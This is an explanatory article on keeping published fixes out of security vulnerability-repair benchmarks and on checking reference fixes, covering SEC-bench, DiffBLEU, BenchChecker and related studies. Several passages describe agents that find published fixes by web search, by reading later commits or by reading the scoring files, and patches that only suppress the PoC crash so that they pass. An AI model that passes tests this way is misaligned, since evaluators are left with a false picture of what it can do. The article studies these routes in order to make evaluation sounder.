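# Keeping published fixes out of security repair benchmarks, and checking that the fixes used as answers work

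## How repair benchmarks score a fix, and how the published fix gets in

A security repair benchmark measures how well a program can fix known flaws in software. The program being tested, called the repair system, is now usually an agent, which is a language model that can read files, run commands and edit code over many steps. The repair system receives flawed software and must change the code to remove the flaw without breaking the software. The benchmark scores the change automatically, and researchers compare systems by the share of flaws each one repairs.

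Designers mostly build these benchmarks from old flaws that the vendor or the project's developers have already repaired in public, because they can check a new fix against the published one. But a repair system that has seen the published fix can copy it, in which case the score measures recall or search. The published fix, or the record of it, may also be wrong.

### What a task contains

Meta gives a small example of a flaw in C code in its announcement of the benchmark AutoPatchBench. A function sets aside eight bytes of memory for text, then copies in whatever text it receives without checking the length. Text that is too long overwrites neighbouring memory and crashes the program. The fix is to copy at most seven characters and end the text there.

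For a flaw like this, the repair system gets the project's source code from before the fix and usually a description, which may be a bug report, a crash report or the text of an advisory. An advisory is a public notice of a flaw, often listing the affected versions, a fixed version and a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalogue. Some benchmarks also provide a proof of concept (PoC), an input or program that triggers the flaw. A long string of the letter A would trigger the one in Meta's function. SEC-bench, a benchmark of C and C++ flaws, provides a PoC with every task, according to *PatchBench* (2026).

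The designers are supposed to withhold the reference fix, the fix that the benchmark treats as correct. It may be the published fix or an edited version of it. In open-source projects, it normally comes from the fix commit, the recorded change in the project's version history that repairs the flaw.

Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, score a patch in four steps. First, they rebuild the software with the patch. Second, they run the PoC ten times, because some flaws trigger only intermittently, and the flaw must not cause a crash in any run. Third, they run the project's existing tests to catch damage elsewhere. Fourth, they add the developer's test, which the project's developers added with the published fix, and run the tests again. Some benchmarks run the PoC but neither set of tests.

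An example from the same paper shows why the developer's test matters. In the web language PHP, the function `range()` crashed when given a decimal number and an empty list. PHP's developers corrected how the function tells text from numbers. A cruder patch rejects every pair of arguments that mixes text with something else. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's older tests. But the cruder patch fails the developer's test, which checks that PHP accepts `range(9.9, '0')` and treats the text '0' as a number, as it is meant to.

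Before any scoring begins, benchmark designers also use the reference fix to check their own tests. In *Vul4Py*, Bui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start from advisories for Python software that show some sign of a PoC. They keep an advisory only if it leads to exactly one fix commit and that commit adds or changes a test. They then read each test to confirm that it checks the reported flaw, and pin the version of every library the software needs so that the result does not depend on when someone runs it. A task enters the benchmark only if the security test fails on the vulnerable version and passes on the repaired one, and the project's other tests pass on both.

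### One flaw from report to benchmark

A flaw in xz, a package for reading and writing compressed files in the programming language Go, shows how a task comes about. It began with a flaw in Go's own standard library, CVE-2020-16845, which became public in August 2020. The flaw was in `ReadUvarint`, a function that reads whole numbers of varying length. Each byte carries seven bits of the value and one bit that signals whether another byte follows, so a 64-bit number needs at most ten bytes. The function didn't enforce that limit and kept reading for as long as the input signalled more, so an attacker could keep it busy forever.

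The xz package had its own version of the function, with the same fault. GitHub user 0xdecaf reported it, and the security company Snyk's notice *Infinite Loop* (2020) dates the disclosure to 19 August 2020. The repair came in xz release 0.5.8. According to the developer's *Release Notes v0.5.8*, the function now stops if it has read more than ten bytes, and a test covers this. The Linux distribution Fedora (2020) had packaged the release by 20 August.

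At first the xz flaw had no CVE number of its own, and both Fedora and Snyk filed it under the number of the standard library flaw. The Go vulnerability database listed it on 14 April 2021 in its *Vulnerability Report* (2021). It received its own number on 28 April, eight months after the release. Its entry in OSV, a public database of open-source flaws, is *CVE-2021-29482* (2021), which gives a fixed version (0.5.8), a workaround (limit the size of the compressed input) and a link to a fix commit, 69c6093. A benchmark can use any of these as its remedy label, its record of what repairs the flaw.

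Le and colleagues later made the flaw one of their 112 tasks, years after the fix was published on the open web. The repair system gets the xz source code from just before the fix. The PoC is a short Go program, and the reference fix and the developer's test both come from commit 69c6093.

### Three routes of leakage

Leakage is any route by which information about the published fix reaches the repair system being scored. One route is the training data, the vast collection of text and code, much of it public, that a model learns from. If this data includes the fix commit or an article about it, the model may produce a memorised fix, which it reproduces from the data instead of working out. Model developers usually state a training cutoff, the date after which they say the training data contains nothing, but outsiders can rarely check this. Nong, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *The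 Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* that when the training data is secret, nobody can assume that a model has not seen the test.

An agent with a network connection can also find the published fix during the run by searching the web for the flaw, opening the project's page, or installing a newer release and reading its source code. This usually takes little skill, because the description of the flaw tends to contain a CVE number, an issue number or a function name. Le and colleagues note that switching off the search tool is not enough, since an agent can download the same pages from the command line. Designers also have a good reason to leave the network on, because agents often need to install the libraries that a project depends on.

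The last route is through answer files that the agent can read. A full copy of a project's version history includes the commits made after the vulnerable one. The fix commit is usually among the next few, and the agent can list them with one command. A careless set-up also lets the agent read the scoring program's files, which include the reference fix and the developer's test. Even a settings file can reveal the fix if it contains the fix commit's identifier.

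The literature has no common name for the ways a published fix gets in. Hamin and Edelman, writing in 2025 for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), call both lookup and answer files "solution contamination". They distinguish this from training-data contamination and warn that it can occur even when a task is newer than the model. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), which covers general question-answering benchmarks rather than security ones, similarly distinguishes what a model learned in training from what it finds by searching.

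### A dated example

In an invented example, a flaw becomes public on 10 March and the vendor releases a fix on 14 March. A model has a training cutoff of 30 June that year, and researchers evaluate it on 1 November.

The published fix can get in by all three routes here. At the cutoff it had been public for 108 days, so the training data may well include it. By November it had been public for more than seven months, and any agent with a network connection could look for it. The task's files may also contain it if the designers didn't prepare them carefully.

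The designers can respond with a freeze, which means setting a cutoff date before evaluation and keeping any later release, advisory or code change from the repair system. Suppose the cutoff is 9 March. They supply the source code as it stood that day, delete any later commits, move the scoring files where the system can't access them, and replace the network with a saved copy of the software packages available then. They also have to write their own description of the flaw, because the advisory came out the day after the cutoff.

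The table shows the effect of adding the freeze and of moving the cutoff to 28 February. It assumes that the fix first appeared on 14 March and that the stated cutoff is accurate.

| Training cutoff | Freeze | Training data | Lookup | Answer files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June | none | open | open | depends on the set-up |
| 28 February | none | closed | open | depends on the set-up |
| 30 June | 9 March | open | closed | closed |
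| 28 February | 9 March | closed | closed | closed |

Freezing the environment does not remove a fix that the model has already learned. With the June training cutoff, the agent may still write out the 14 March fix from memory, even in a sealed environment dated 9 March. Only using a newer flaw or a model with an earlier cutoff prevents this.

Even in the bottom row, the fix may already be public, because developers often repair a flaw in their public version history before anyone announces it. If the fix commit in the example dates from 20 February, it predates both the cutoff and the freeze, so neither keeps it out. A designer who went by the xz flaw's CVE date of April 2021 would have judged it new to a model with a cutoff at the end of 2020, but the fix had been public for four months by that cutoff. A model could also have learned the repair from the similar flaw in Go's standard library,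 without seeing the xz commit.

The researchers could also set the freeze at 12 March, between disclosure and release. The agent could then read the advisory but not the vendor's fix, which is roughly the position of a defender who cannot wait for the vendor. The researchers would need to check the advisory, since it may describe a workaround or link to a fix commit that is already public. Or they could run the whole evaluation on 12 March, with a model that exists by then, and score the patches once the vendor has released its fix. That removes most of the worry about leakage, but it works only for flaws that the researchers happen to catch during those four days.

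### How a remedy label goes wrong

Suppose nothing leaks at all. The scores can still be wrong if the remedy label is.

A label may point to the wrong commit. The OSV record for xz lists two commits under "fixed" but links to only one of them as the fix, so designers who read different fields could choose different reference fixes. OSV's *Withdrawn Advisory* (2021) is a worse case. It describes the flaw in Go's standard library but lists xz as the affected package and xz 0.5.8 as the fixed version, and its links include the xz fix commit. A designer who relied on it would have paired one project's flaw with another project's repair. It stayed in circulation from December 2021 until it was withdrawn in October 2025.

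A benchmark can also mislabel a vulnerable version as fixed if it drops the suffix from a version number. Debian's page on the xz flaw, *CVE-2021-29482*, lists version 0.5.6-2 as fixed, while OSV lists 0.5.6 as vulnerable. Both are probably right, because the "-2" marks Debian's own revision of the package, and Linux distributions often add a repair to an older release instead of moving to the new one.

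The fix itself may be incomplete, stopping the PoC but leaving another way to reach the same flaw. Nong and colleagues note that a PoC shows that the flaw can be reached, but not whether other paths lead to it, and that a patch shows only that a developer changed the code to address the flaw. To find the gap, someone has to attack the patched version again with different inputs.

Unrelated edits are a more common problem. Release 0.5.8 of xz, which fixed the endless loop, also added unrelated support for files without a checksum. A single commit can also mix a fix with other changes. For this reason, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *PATCHEVAL*, had security researchers manually trim 1,000 fixes to the lines needed to remove each flaw, and a second team reviewed the results. Trimming carries some risk too, because no developer released the edited fix, and a line that looks like tidying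 may be needed.

A wrong reference fix affects scores differently depending on how the benchmark uses it. AutoPatchBench compares the internal state of the patched program with that of a program carrying the reference fix. If the reference fix is wrong, a correct patch can fail the comparison and a patch with the same mistake can pass. A wrong fix also affects benchmarks that rely on tests, because designers keep only tests that the reference fix passes. If the fix is incomplete, it fails any test that would reveal the remaining flaw, so the designers discard that test. If the fix commit also added a feature, the developer's test may check for that feature, and a patch that fixes only the flaw would then fail.

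These errors can lower one system's score and raise another's, which can change their ranking. Imagine 100 tasks, of which 10 have a flawed reference fix, so that a correct patch fails and a patch with the developers' mistake passes. A system that repairs all 100 vulnerabilities correctly scores 90. Another system correctly repairs 85 of the 90 vulnerabilities with sound reference fixes and happens to make the developers' mistake on the other 10. It scores 95 and ranks first, although it leaves 15 vulnerabilities unfixed.

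## SEC-bench and the agent patches that match the developers' own

Training data is usually secret, so in September 2026 researchers at the University of Maryland looked for indirect evidence that models had memorised published fixes. For *PatchBench*, they had current models and agents repair the 300 flaws in SEC-bench and measured how closely each patch resembled the developers' own. About a quarter of the agents' patches were close matches.

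### From 34.0% to 97.3%

Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built *SEC-bench* mostly with language models. They searched 38,201 entries in the OSV database for C and C++ flaws that a sanitizer can detect. During compilation, a sanitizer adds checks that print a report when the program misuses memory. One agent got each project to compile, and another produced a working PoC. A "fixer" agent cut the fix commits down to the lines that repair the flaw, or wrote its own patch if no fix commit worked. 200 flaws from 29 projects passed every check.

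Two of the researchers then inspected the tasks by hand. Developers sometimes post draft patches in bug reports, so the researchers deleted these to stop agents from copying them. They kept the rest of the discussion because engineers often rely on it.

A patch passes SEC-bench if the project compiles and the original PoC no longer triggers a sanitizer report. The benchmark runs neither the project's existing tests nor the developer's test. In 2025 the best patching score was 34.0%, from the open-source agent OpenHands running Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A year later, the Maryland researchers ran OpenAI's coding agent Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, and it scored 97.3%.

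The two runs differ in tasks and budget as well as model. In *AgenticRepair*, Fu, Mei and colleagues (2026) note that the 2025 score covers only the original 200 tasks. The designers later added 100 flaws from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for finding crashes in open-source software by feeding it unusual inputs. The extra tasks probably explain little of the rise, since Fu and colleagues' system passed 75% of the older tasks and 70% of the newer ones. The budget also grew, from $1.50 per task for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to $5.

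Many of the failures in 2025 had little to do with security. Lee and colleagues found that 62% of OpenHands' failures were patches in an invalid format. For one flaw in the multimedia software GPAC, OpenHands changed about 7,000 lines, while the other agents changed fewer than ten. An agent could improve its results a lot just by submitting small patches in a valid format.

Better agent design helped too. Fu and colleagues' system splits the work among four agents, which study the code, the crash and the project's history before writing a patch. With GPT-5.2 it passed 73.3% of the 300 tasks, while a simpler agent with the same model passed 44.7%. So the score could have risen a lot without any memorised fixes. But the flaws and their fixes had been public for years, and the Maryland researchers wanted to know how much the agents were reproducing those fixes.

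### How DiffBLEU scores a match

One patch for OpenEXR, a library for image files, shows why they needed a new measure. The developers had fixed a flaw by adding a bounds check that prints an error message and returns. Codex added the same check in the same place, with the same return value, but it also added a comment, worded the error message differently and changed the limit of a loop. The two patches would look quite different in an ordinary text comparison.

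The researchers' measure, DiffBLEU, adapts an existing score for comparing code called CodeBLEU. It combines four scores, each between 0 and 1:

DiffBLEU = 0.3 × BLEU + 0.3 × weighted BLEU + 0.2 × syntax match + 0.2 × data-flow match

BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures how many short runs of tokens (words and symbols) in the agent's patch also occur in the developers' patch. Weighted BLEU does the same but gives more weight to programming keywords, such as `if` and `return`. The syntax match is the share of branches in the agent's syntax tree, produced by parsing the code, that also appear in the developers' tree. The data-flow match is the share of dependencies between variables in the agent's code that also appear in the developers' code.

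The two BLEU scores cover only the changed lines. The tokenizer keeps tokens from added lines separate from those in removed lines, because otherwise a patch that adds a check could match one that deletes it. It also drops comments and replaces literal values, such as the text of an error message, with placeholders. In the OpenEXR example, the new comment and the reworded message therefore no longer count as differences, and the only remaining difference is the loop.

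The syntax and data-flow scores also cover the surrounding code, because the same line can have different effects in different places. If the scores compared whole functions, code that neither patch touched would outweigh the change. The researchers therefore keep only the control flow around the change and the statements that define or depend on its variables.

They count a patch as memorised if it scores above 0.75. A patch that scores 0.8 on both BLEU measures and 0.7 on both context measures counts, because its total is 0.24 + 0.24 + 0.14 + 0.14 = 0.76. If one of the context scores were 0.6, the total would be 0.74 and the patch would not count. Identical changed lines are not enough on their own, because they contribute at most 0.6. The two context scores must also average more than 0.375.

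To set the threshold, the team had the model Kimi K2.6 patch 100 flaws from ARVO, a collection of reproducible flaws in open-source C and C++ projects. Three security researchers decided by majority vote whether each patch was substantially similar to the developers' own. The team then tested the threshold on another 100 flaws. The judges agreed with every match that DiffBLEU found, and they considered 1.1% of the unflagged patches similar.

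These results are good, but the sample is small. If Kimi produced a patch for every flaw, 1.1% is probably one patch out of about 90, and DiffBLEU flagged only about ten. A measure that gets a fifth of its matches wrong would still get ten right in a row about 10% of the time. The judges also assessed only whether the patches looked alike, and had no way of knowing whether Kimi had memorised any of them.

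### Models alone and models as agents

The researchers tested three models in two settings. In the simpler one, they gave the model the code the developers had changed, usually a function, and asked for a patch. The model could not see the rest of the project or run anything. In the other, the model worked as an agent with the whole project, the sanitizer report, the PoC and commands to build and test the software. The table shows the share of patches that scored above 0.75.

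| Model | Alone | As an agent | Agent software |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.3% | 22.0% | Codex |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.7% | 27.7% | Claude Code |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.0% | 24.3% | OpenHands |
| Average | 11% | 25% | |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, this is a rise from about 25 patches to 66. The result is surprising because the researchers gave the model the right piece of code when it worked alone, while the agent had to find it.

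The researchers hypothesise that agents give the model better code context, which helps it produce more memorised content. They did not test this, and the rise has other possible explanations. An agent can see how a project usually handles errors and which helper functions it has, so it can write a fix in the project's style, as the developers did. It can also run the PoC and revise a patch that fails, which alone would raise the scores if working patches tend to resemble one another more than broken ones do. Comparing only the patches that passed in both settings would help to separate these effects.

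The agents may also have found some of the fixes online or in a project's version history, as Le and colleagues warn. A model working alone has access to neither. The Maryland researchers report disabling web tools when they ran agents on their own benchmark, but do not report doing so for the SEC-bench runs. Lee and colleagues had disabled browsing in their original tests. Disabling web access would not stop an agent from reading a later commit left in the project's files.

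### Does a close match mean a memorised fix?

Many security fixes are short and have one natural form. In Meta's example of the eight-byte buffer, two programmers working independently would probably write nearly the same line. The average reference fix in SEC-bench changes 17.3 lines, and a few very long fixes, the longest changing 650 lines, raise that average. Agents in SEC-bench are also told to make "minimal changes", which makes them more likely to choose the obvious repair.

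DiffBLEU ignores some of the details that would best distinguish memory from reasoning, such as the wording of error messages. Almost any competent fix for a missing bounds check will add the check, but programmers can word an error message in countless ways, so an identical message would be much stronger evidence of copying. In the OpenEXR example, Codex wrote a different message, and the tokenizer removed the difference. Ignoring the wording makes sense for finding patches that do the same thing, but it makes a match weaker evidence of memory.

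The study lacks a base rate for how often a model scores above 0.75 on a flaw whose fix it cannot have seen. If that rate were 5%, most of the agents' matches would need another explanation, most obviously memory of the fix, but if it were 20%, few matches would be left to explain that way.

Lee and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2025, using pass rates instead of similarity scores. They chose 15 flaws from before each model's training cutoff and 15 from after it. GPT-4o repaired five of the older flaws and six of the newer ones, while Claude 3 Haiku repaired three and two. They found no significant difference between older and newer flaws (p = 0.27) in a test that also covered the models' attempts to write PoCs. With so few tasks, the test could have detected only a very large effect. They also dated each flaw by when someone reserved its CVE number, but a fix can be public months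 before that, as in the xz example.

In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) reject similarity as a test of whether a model remembers the fix for an ordinary bug, because a model can work out a matching fix from the bug report, or remember the idea of a fix and write it differently. If the same holds for security flaws, the 25% could be too high or too low as a measure of memory.

Fu and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion from the Maryland researchers on the same benchmark. They compared 298 of their system's patches with the reference fixes, and none was identical. They also measured overlap by dividing the number of changed lines shared by each patch and its reference fix by the number of distinct changed lines in the two combined. The average was 0.12, and two patches reached 0.70. They concluded that their system writes new repairs rather than reproducing memorised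 ones.

But their measure is much stricter than DiffBLEU. Suppose the developers add four lines: a condition, an error message, a return statement and a closing bracket. An agent adds the same four with a different message, plus a comment, and also replaces one line elsewhere. The patches share three of eight distinct lines, so they score 0.375 even though the repair is the same. Extra lines also lower the score. Successful patches in Fu and colleagues' study changed a median of 32 lines, and a patch of that length that contained every line of a ten-line reference fix would score only about 0.31. Their results rule out word-for-word copying, at least for GPT-5.2 in their system, but not the looser matches DiffBLEU is designed to find.

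In their own benchmark, the Maryland researchers altered the code so that the published fix no longer applies, and the share of patches scoring above 0.75 fell to between 0% and 1.4%. The drop could be because agents could no longer rely on remembered fixes, but the researchers had also picked flaws whose repair lies away from the place where the program crashes. About 40% of the patches scored zero, which the researchers take to mean that the agents changed a different part of the code entirely. An agent that looks in the wrong place will not match the reference fix, even if it remembers the published one. The researchers say that they did not set out to identify memorised training data, only to raise awareness that models can learn from old patches and produce very similar ones.

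Even if every close match were a memorised fix, these matches would not explain most of the jump from 34.0% to 97.3%. Codex passed about 292 tasks, and removing all 66 of its close matches still leaves at least 226, or 75% of the benchmark. Some of the remaining patches are poor repairs for a different reason. In 92 tasks, the developers' fix lies outside the functions listed in the crash report, yet 64% of the agent's patches for these tasks changed one of the listed functions and passed. Many of these probably just stop the crash where it appears, which is enough to pass a benchmark that runs a single PoC.

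### Moving the marker

Camporese and Massacci (2025), in *Repairing vulnerabilities without invisible hands*, propose a test that does not rely on similarity. The paper is a registered report, a study plan that researchers publish before they have results. They suspect that earlier studies overstated language models' ability to repair code because they showed the models exactly which line to repair. These studies often also removed the faulty code and asked the model to fill the gap, which makes it easy to reproduce a known fix.

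The researchers plan to give the model vulnerable Java functions with the faulty line marked by the comment "// BUG", but to move some of the markers two, four or eight lines up or down. They will count how many patches pass both the project's tests and a test for the flaw. A model that works from the marked line should rarely find the right repair if the marker is far off. A model that has memorised the fix may ignore the marker and write the fix anyway, so the distance should make no difference.

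Camporese and Massacci tried this on GPT-3.5 with a nine-line function that converts the items in a list to decimal numbers. The function wrongly assumes that every item is a number. When the marker was four lines too high, on a line containing only a curly bracket, the model still wrote the developers' fix. When the marker was two lines too low, on the line that returns the result, the model described a flaw that was not there and wrote a wrong patch. They expect this asymmetry because they think a model can still complete the code from memory when the marker is above the flaw, while a marker below it may mislead the model.

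To support their hypothesis, they need to show that small and large shifts lead to about the same number of correct patches. They plan to use an equivalence test, as drug regulators do when comparing a generic medicine with the original. The test sets the largest difference that would be too small to matter, then checks whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction. An ordinary significance test cannot show that the numbers are about the same, because it may miss a real difference when there is little data. Ruling out a larger difference will be difficult with the 50 to 100 flaws in their datasets.

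The reasoning also has a problem, because the distance might make no difference even to a model that had memorised nothing. A capable model could ignore a "BUG" comment next to a bracket, read the other eight lines and find the real flaw, as a good programmer would.

Camporese and Massacci plan to address this partly by including rewritten versions of the flaws, with different names or a different structure, for which nobody has published a fix. A model that relies on memory of the exact code should do worse on these. But they also expect a memorising model to recognise code whose names are in another language, because language models translate well. If so, equal scores on the original and renamed versions would not rule out memorisation. Changing the program's structure might be a better test. They also plan to test older model versions that predate one of the datasets.

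No results from the study seem to have appeared by early December 2026. The closest published evidence comes from Wei and colleagues, who gave three leading models correct, incorrect or no line markers. The models repaired an average of 46.3 flaws without markers, 54.3 with the right lines marked and 42.7 with the wrong ones. They clearly used the markers, so they were not simply reciting fixes regardless of the prompt. But wrong markers lowered the average by fewer than four repairs, so the models found most of the fixes another way, either by reading the code or by remembering it.

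## BenchChecker and the question whether a fix was in the training data

BenchChecker, a tool by Wu and colleagues, uses a model's text output and a project's public history to estimate whether the published fix was in the training data. They use this evidence because comparing patches cannot show whether a model worked out a fix or remembered it. They built the tool for ordinary bugs in Python and Java, not security flaws, and most research on this question has the same focus.

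Similarity between a model's fix and the published one can mislead as a test of whether the published fix was in the training data. For example, a bug report for the web framework Flask asks for a `ValueError` when someone gives a component an empty name, and the published fix raises one. A model that had never seen the fix would probably write almost the same two lines. Conversely, an agent may rework a remembered fix so many times that a measure such as DiffBLEU no longer gives it a high similarity score.

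### Reading a model's confidence

Earlier researchers looked at how confidently a model predicts a text, on the theory that it predicts text from its training data more confidently. This is a form of membership inference, which means working out from a model's behaviour whether a given sample was in its training data. *Keep Evaluation Fair* (2026) describes another form, in which researchers train their own model on known data, then train a classifier to distinguish that model's output on its training samples from its output on new ones.

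In *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*, Ramos, Canelas and colleagues (2024) gave models files that already contained the published fix. They measured how much probability each model assigned to the text and how often it predicted the next five tokens exactly. On Defects4J, a widely used set of Java bugs, Salesforce's codegen-multi predicted 82% of these five-token sequences, compared with 48% in Java projects from 2024. It also completed part of one fixed file word for word, including the comments. The larger Llama 3.1 model predicted 51% on Defects4J and 41% on the new projects, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of less memorisation.

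These scores cover whole files, while a fix often changes only a few lines. Ramos and colleagues acknowledge that a model that had seen only the buggy version would score nearly as well as one that had seen the fix. Wu and colleagues tried four methods of this kind on six benchmarks and found them little better than guessing. One fix, in the astronomy library Astropy, replaces the number `1` with the variable `right`, and the methods gave the code almost the same score before and after the change. The methods also require the probabilities that a model assigns to each token, but many commercial models return only text.

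### Was the project in the training data?

BenchChecker works in two stages. The first, the repository presence test, uses pieces of the project's code called signature snippets. The model receives the beginning of each snippet and must supply a single target word. It answers each query many times, and the query counts as a hit if any answer contains the exact word.

A hit is weak evidence of memorisation if the model could have guessed the word, so the snippets must meet three criteria. The snippet must occur more than once in the project, because models memorise repeated text more readily. The target word must be rare in other projects, so that general programming knowledge is not enough to predict it. The beginning of the snippet must also give few clues to the word. The researchers check this by measuring the probability that a small language model assigns to the word, since small models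 memorise less and rely more on context.

In a trial on StarCoder, an open code model, the test classified every project correctly when it used all three criteria. Without the repetition rule, it found only 43% of the projects that were in the training data. Without the rarity rule, it wrongly flagged 49% of the projects that were not in the training data, and without the rule on clues, it wrongly flagged 32% of them.

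The test then asks whether the model scored more hits than guessing would produce. If guessing succeeds with probability P₀, the chance of at least k hits in n queries is:

p = Σ (from i = k to n) C(n, i) × P₀ⁱ × (1 − P₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i queries out of n. Suppose a model scores 6 hits in 20 queries and P₀ is 0.1. Guessing would produce two hits on average, and six or more only about 1.1% of the time (p ≈ 0.011). That is below the usual limit of 0.05, so under this test the project counts as having been in the training data.

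The result depends heavily on P₀. Java code is more regular than Python and easier to guess, and the researchers got the best results with a P₀ of about 0.2 for Java and 0.08 for Python. At 0.2, the same six hits give p ≈ 0.20, which is not meaningful evidence that the fix was in the training data. The formula also treats the queries as independent, but snippets from one project often resemble each other, so a model that guesses one may guess several. The researchers remove near-duplicates to reduce this problem. They also give more weight to hits on rare words with few clues, so the actual calculation is more complex than the formula.

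Copied code causes most of the false alarms. The researchers ran the test on 580 projects created in late 2023, after the three models' stated training cutoffs. Depending on the model, the test flagged between 68 and 82 projects, when chance alone should produce at most 29. One flagged project was a collection of Java teaching projects, and a similar version of one of these had been on GitHub since 2018.

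### Was the fix still there at the cutoff?

The training data can include a project but not the fix. The second stage, the patch presence test, therefore checks whether the fix is in the last version of the project before the training cutoff. Dataset builders usually collect the latest version of each project, so a fix that developers added years earlier and never removed is probably in the data.

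BenchChecker strips comments and formatting from the published fix and looks for each block of its code in the project's last version. Another model scores how similar the blocks are, and if every block scores above 0.7, BenchChecker counts the fix as present. If the scores are unclear, it takes the corresponding code from the last version, puts it into the buggy program in place of the fix, and runs the benchmark's tests. If they pass, the project still contains an equivalent fix. This catches many fixes that developers later rewrote, but not all. For example, BenchChecker missed a check for forbidden data types in the Java library Jackson after developers moved it into a separate file.

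Whether BenchChecker's verdict is right depends on when the fix was in the code and when the dataset builders collected that code. For example, if they collected code from January to May and the model's developer states a cutoff of 30 June, BenchChecker inspects the project as it stood on 30 June.

| When the fix was in the code | In the training data? | BenchChecker's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Added in February, still there on 30 June | Yes | Exposed (correct) |
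| Added on 15 June, still there on 30 June | No | Exposed (false alarm) |
| Added in February, removed in April | Probably | Not exposed (probable miss) |
| Added and removed the year before | No | Not exposed (correct) |

Wu and colleagues expect few false alarms of this kind because the gap between collection and cutoff is usually short. They found that about 3% of Python fixes and 10% of Java fixes were in a training dataset but missing from the project's last version, mostly because the dataset included old copies of projects.

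Misses may become more common. Chopra (2026), in *Git History Is a Pangenome*, points out that newer training sets often include a project's full history, with every version of every file. In the 12 Python projects behind SWE-bench, a popular benchmark of real bug reports, a fix appears in a median of 18 later versions of the files it changed. A model trained on the full history could learn a fix that the developers removed long before the cutoff.

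For such models, Wu and colleagues suggest dropping every task from any project that the first stage detects. This would remove all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a reviewed subset of SWE-bench, because the first stage detected all 12 projects in every closed model they examined.

### Exposure and memory

To measure BenchChecker's accuracy, the researchers needed models with public training data, so they used three open models and The Stack v2, a huge public collection of code described in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024). For each of the six benchmarks, The Stack v2 contained over 85% of the source projects and between 62% and 79% of the fixes. BenchChecker's AUC was around 0.9, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen exposed task above a randomly chosen unexposed one.

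The answer key has a problem for two of the three models, StarCoder and CodeGen2. Both came out in May 2023, so their developers cannot have trained them on The Stack v2, which contains code up to September 2023. *LessLeak-Bench* (Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues, 2025) describes StarCoder's data as coming from the original Stack, with code from 2015 to 2022. Only the results for StarCoder2 clearly use the right data. For that model, BenchChecker found 98% of the exposed tasks in SWE-bench Verified and wrongly flagged 9% of the others.

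A high score shows that BenchChecker can find a fix in a snapshot of a project's code, but not that the model remembers the fix. The second stage never queries the model. It checks whether the fix was in the project's code on a certain date, and the answer key records whether the fix was in a dataset built from such code at about that date.

Researchers who search training data directly also get very different figures. Zhou and colleagues found 10.6% of SWE-bench Verified in StarCoder's data, while Wu and colleagues found 78.9% of the benchmark's fixes in The Stack v2. StarCoder's data is older, which may explain part of the gap. The method probably explains more, since Zhou's team looked for texts that largely overlap with a benchmark sample, and that search could easily miss a short fix inside a long file.

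Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026), in *Model See, Model Do?*, tested whether seeing a bug or its fix in training affects the code a model writes. They looked up 16,899 one-statement Java bugs in The Stack v2, and for 67% of them found neither the buggy version nor the fixed one. They then had models trained on that data complete the code. The models were only slightly more likely to write the fix if the data contained the fix but not the bug. These models had at most 15 billion parameters, and larger ones tend to memorise more. Still, a flag from BenchChecker is best read as a sign that the model had the chance to memorise the fix.

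Wu and colleagues have not reported running BenchChecker on a security benchmark. Developers rarely have a reason to undo a security fix, so the second stage would probably flag most flaws repaired before the cutoff and leave few tasks for comparison. It also ignores fixes described only in words, though advisories and articles about a flaw often explain the repair. Choosing flaws disclosed after the cutoff avoids some of these problems.

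### Do the remaining tasks get harder?

The researchers applied BenchChecker to 159 leaderboard submissions, 123 of them for SWE-bench Verified. They removed the flagged tasks and recalculated the share of tasks each system solved. The table shows the results for the top system, ByteDance's agent TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code, grouped by how long a person would need to make each fix.

| Time needed | All tasks | Tasks left | Solved before | Solved after |
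|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 57 | 87% | 84% |
| 15 to 60 minutes | 261 | 91 | 79% | 80% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 25 | 45% | 36% |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | 1 | 33% | 0% |
| Total | 500 | 174 | 79% | 75% |

On the tasks that take one to four hours, every system in the top ten lost at least 20% of its original score. Wu and colleagues conclude that models rely more on memory as bugs get harder.

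But removing tasks also changes the difficulty of the benchmark. BenchChecker kept 60% of the tasks in the one-to-four-hour group and only 29% of the quickest ones. One likely reason is that it flags a task only if every block of the fix matches, which is less likely for a long fix. If TRAE had solved each group at its original rate, it would have scored 76.3% on the remaining tasks. The change in the mix of tasks therefore explains about 2.5 of the 4.1 percentage points it lost.

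Comparing tasks within one group removes most of this effect, but the groups are small. In the one-to-four-hour group, TRAE solved 10 of the 17 flagged tasks and 9 of the 25 unflagged ones. By Fisher's exact test, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 21% of the time. The other nine systems also did worse on the unflagged tasks, but they add little independent evidence because all ten attempted the same tasks and seven of the ten used Claude 4 models. Difficulty can also vary a lot within the one-to-four-hour group.

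The effect seems to shrink in newer models. GPT-4, released in 2023, fell from 22.4% to 12.9%, a relative loss of 42.5%, while Doubao-Seed-Code, from 2025, had a relative loss of only 5.2%. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that newer models generalise better. But Doubao-Seed-Code had the smallest loss, and the other 2025 models lost between 9% and 15%. Relative losses also look larger when the starting score is low. In percentage points, GPT-4 lost 9.5 and the 2025 models lost between 4.1 and 9.3, which is a much smaller improvement.

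Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, keep the same tasks but disguise them instead. They reword the bug report, rename files and functions, reorder the code and rewrite the part around the bug without changing what it does. Three models' scores on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 11.2 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score fell by 14.4 points, but the researchers tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage.

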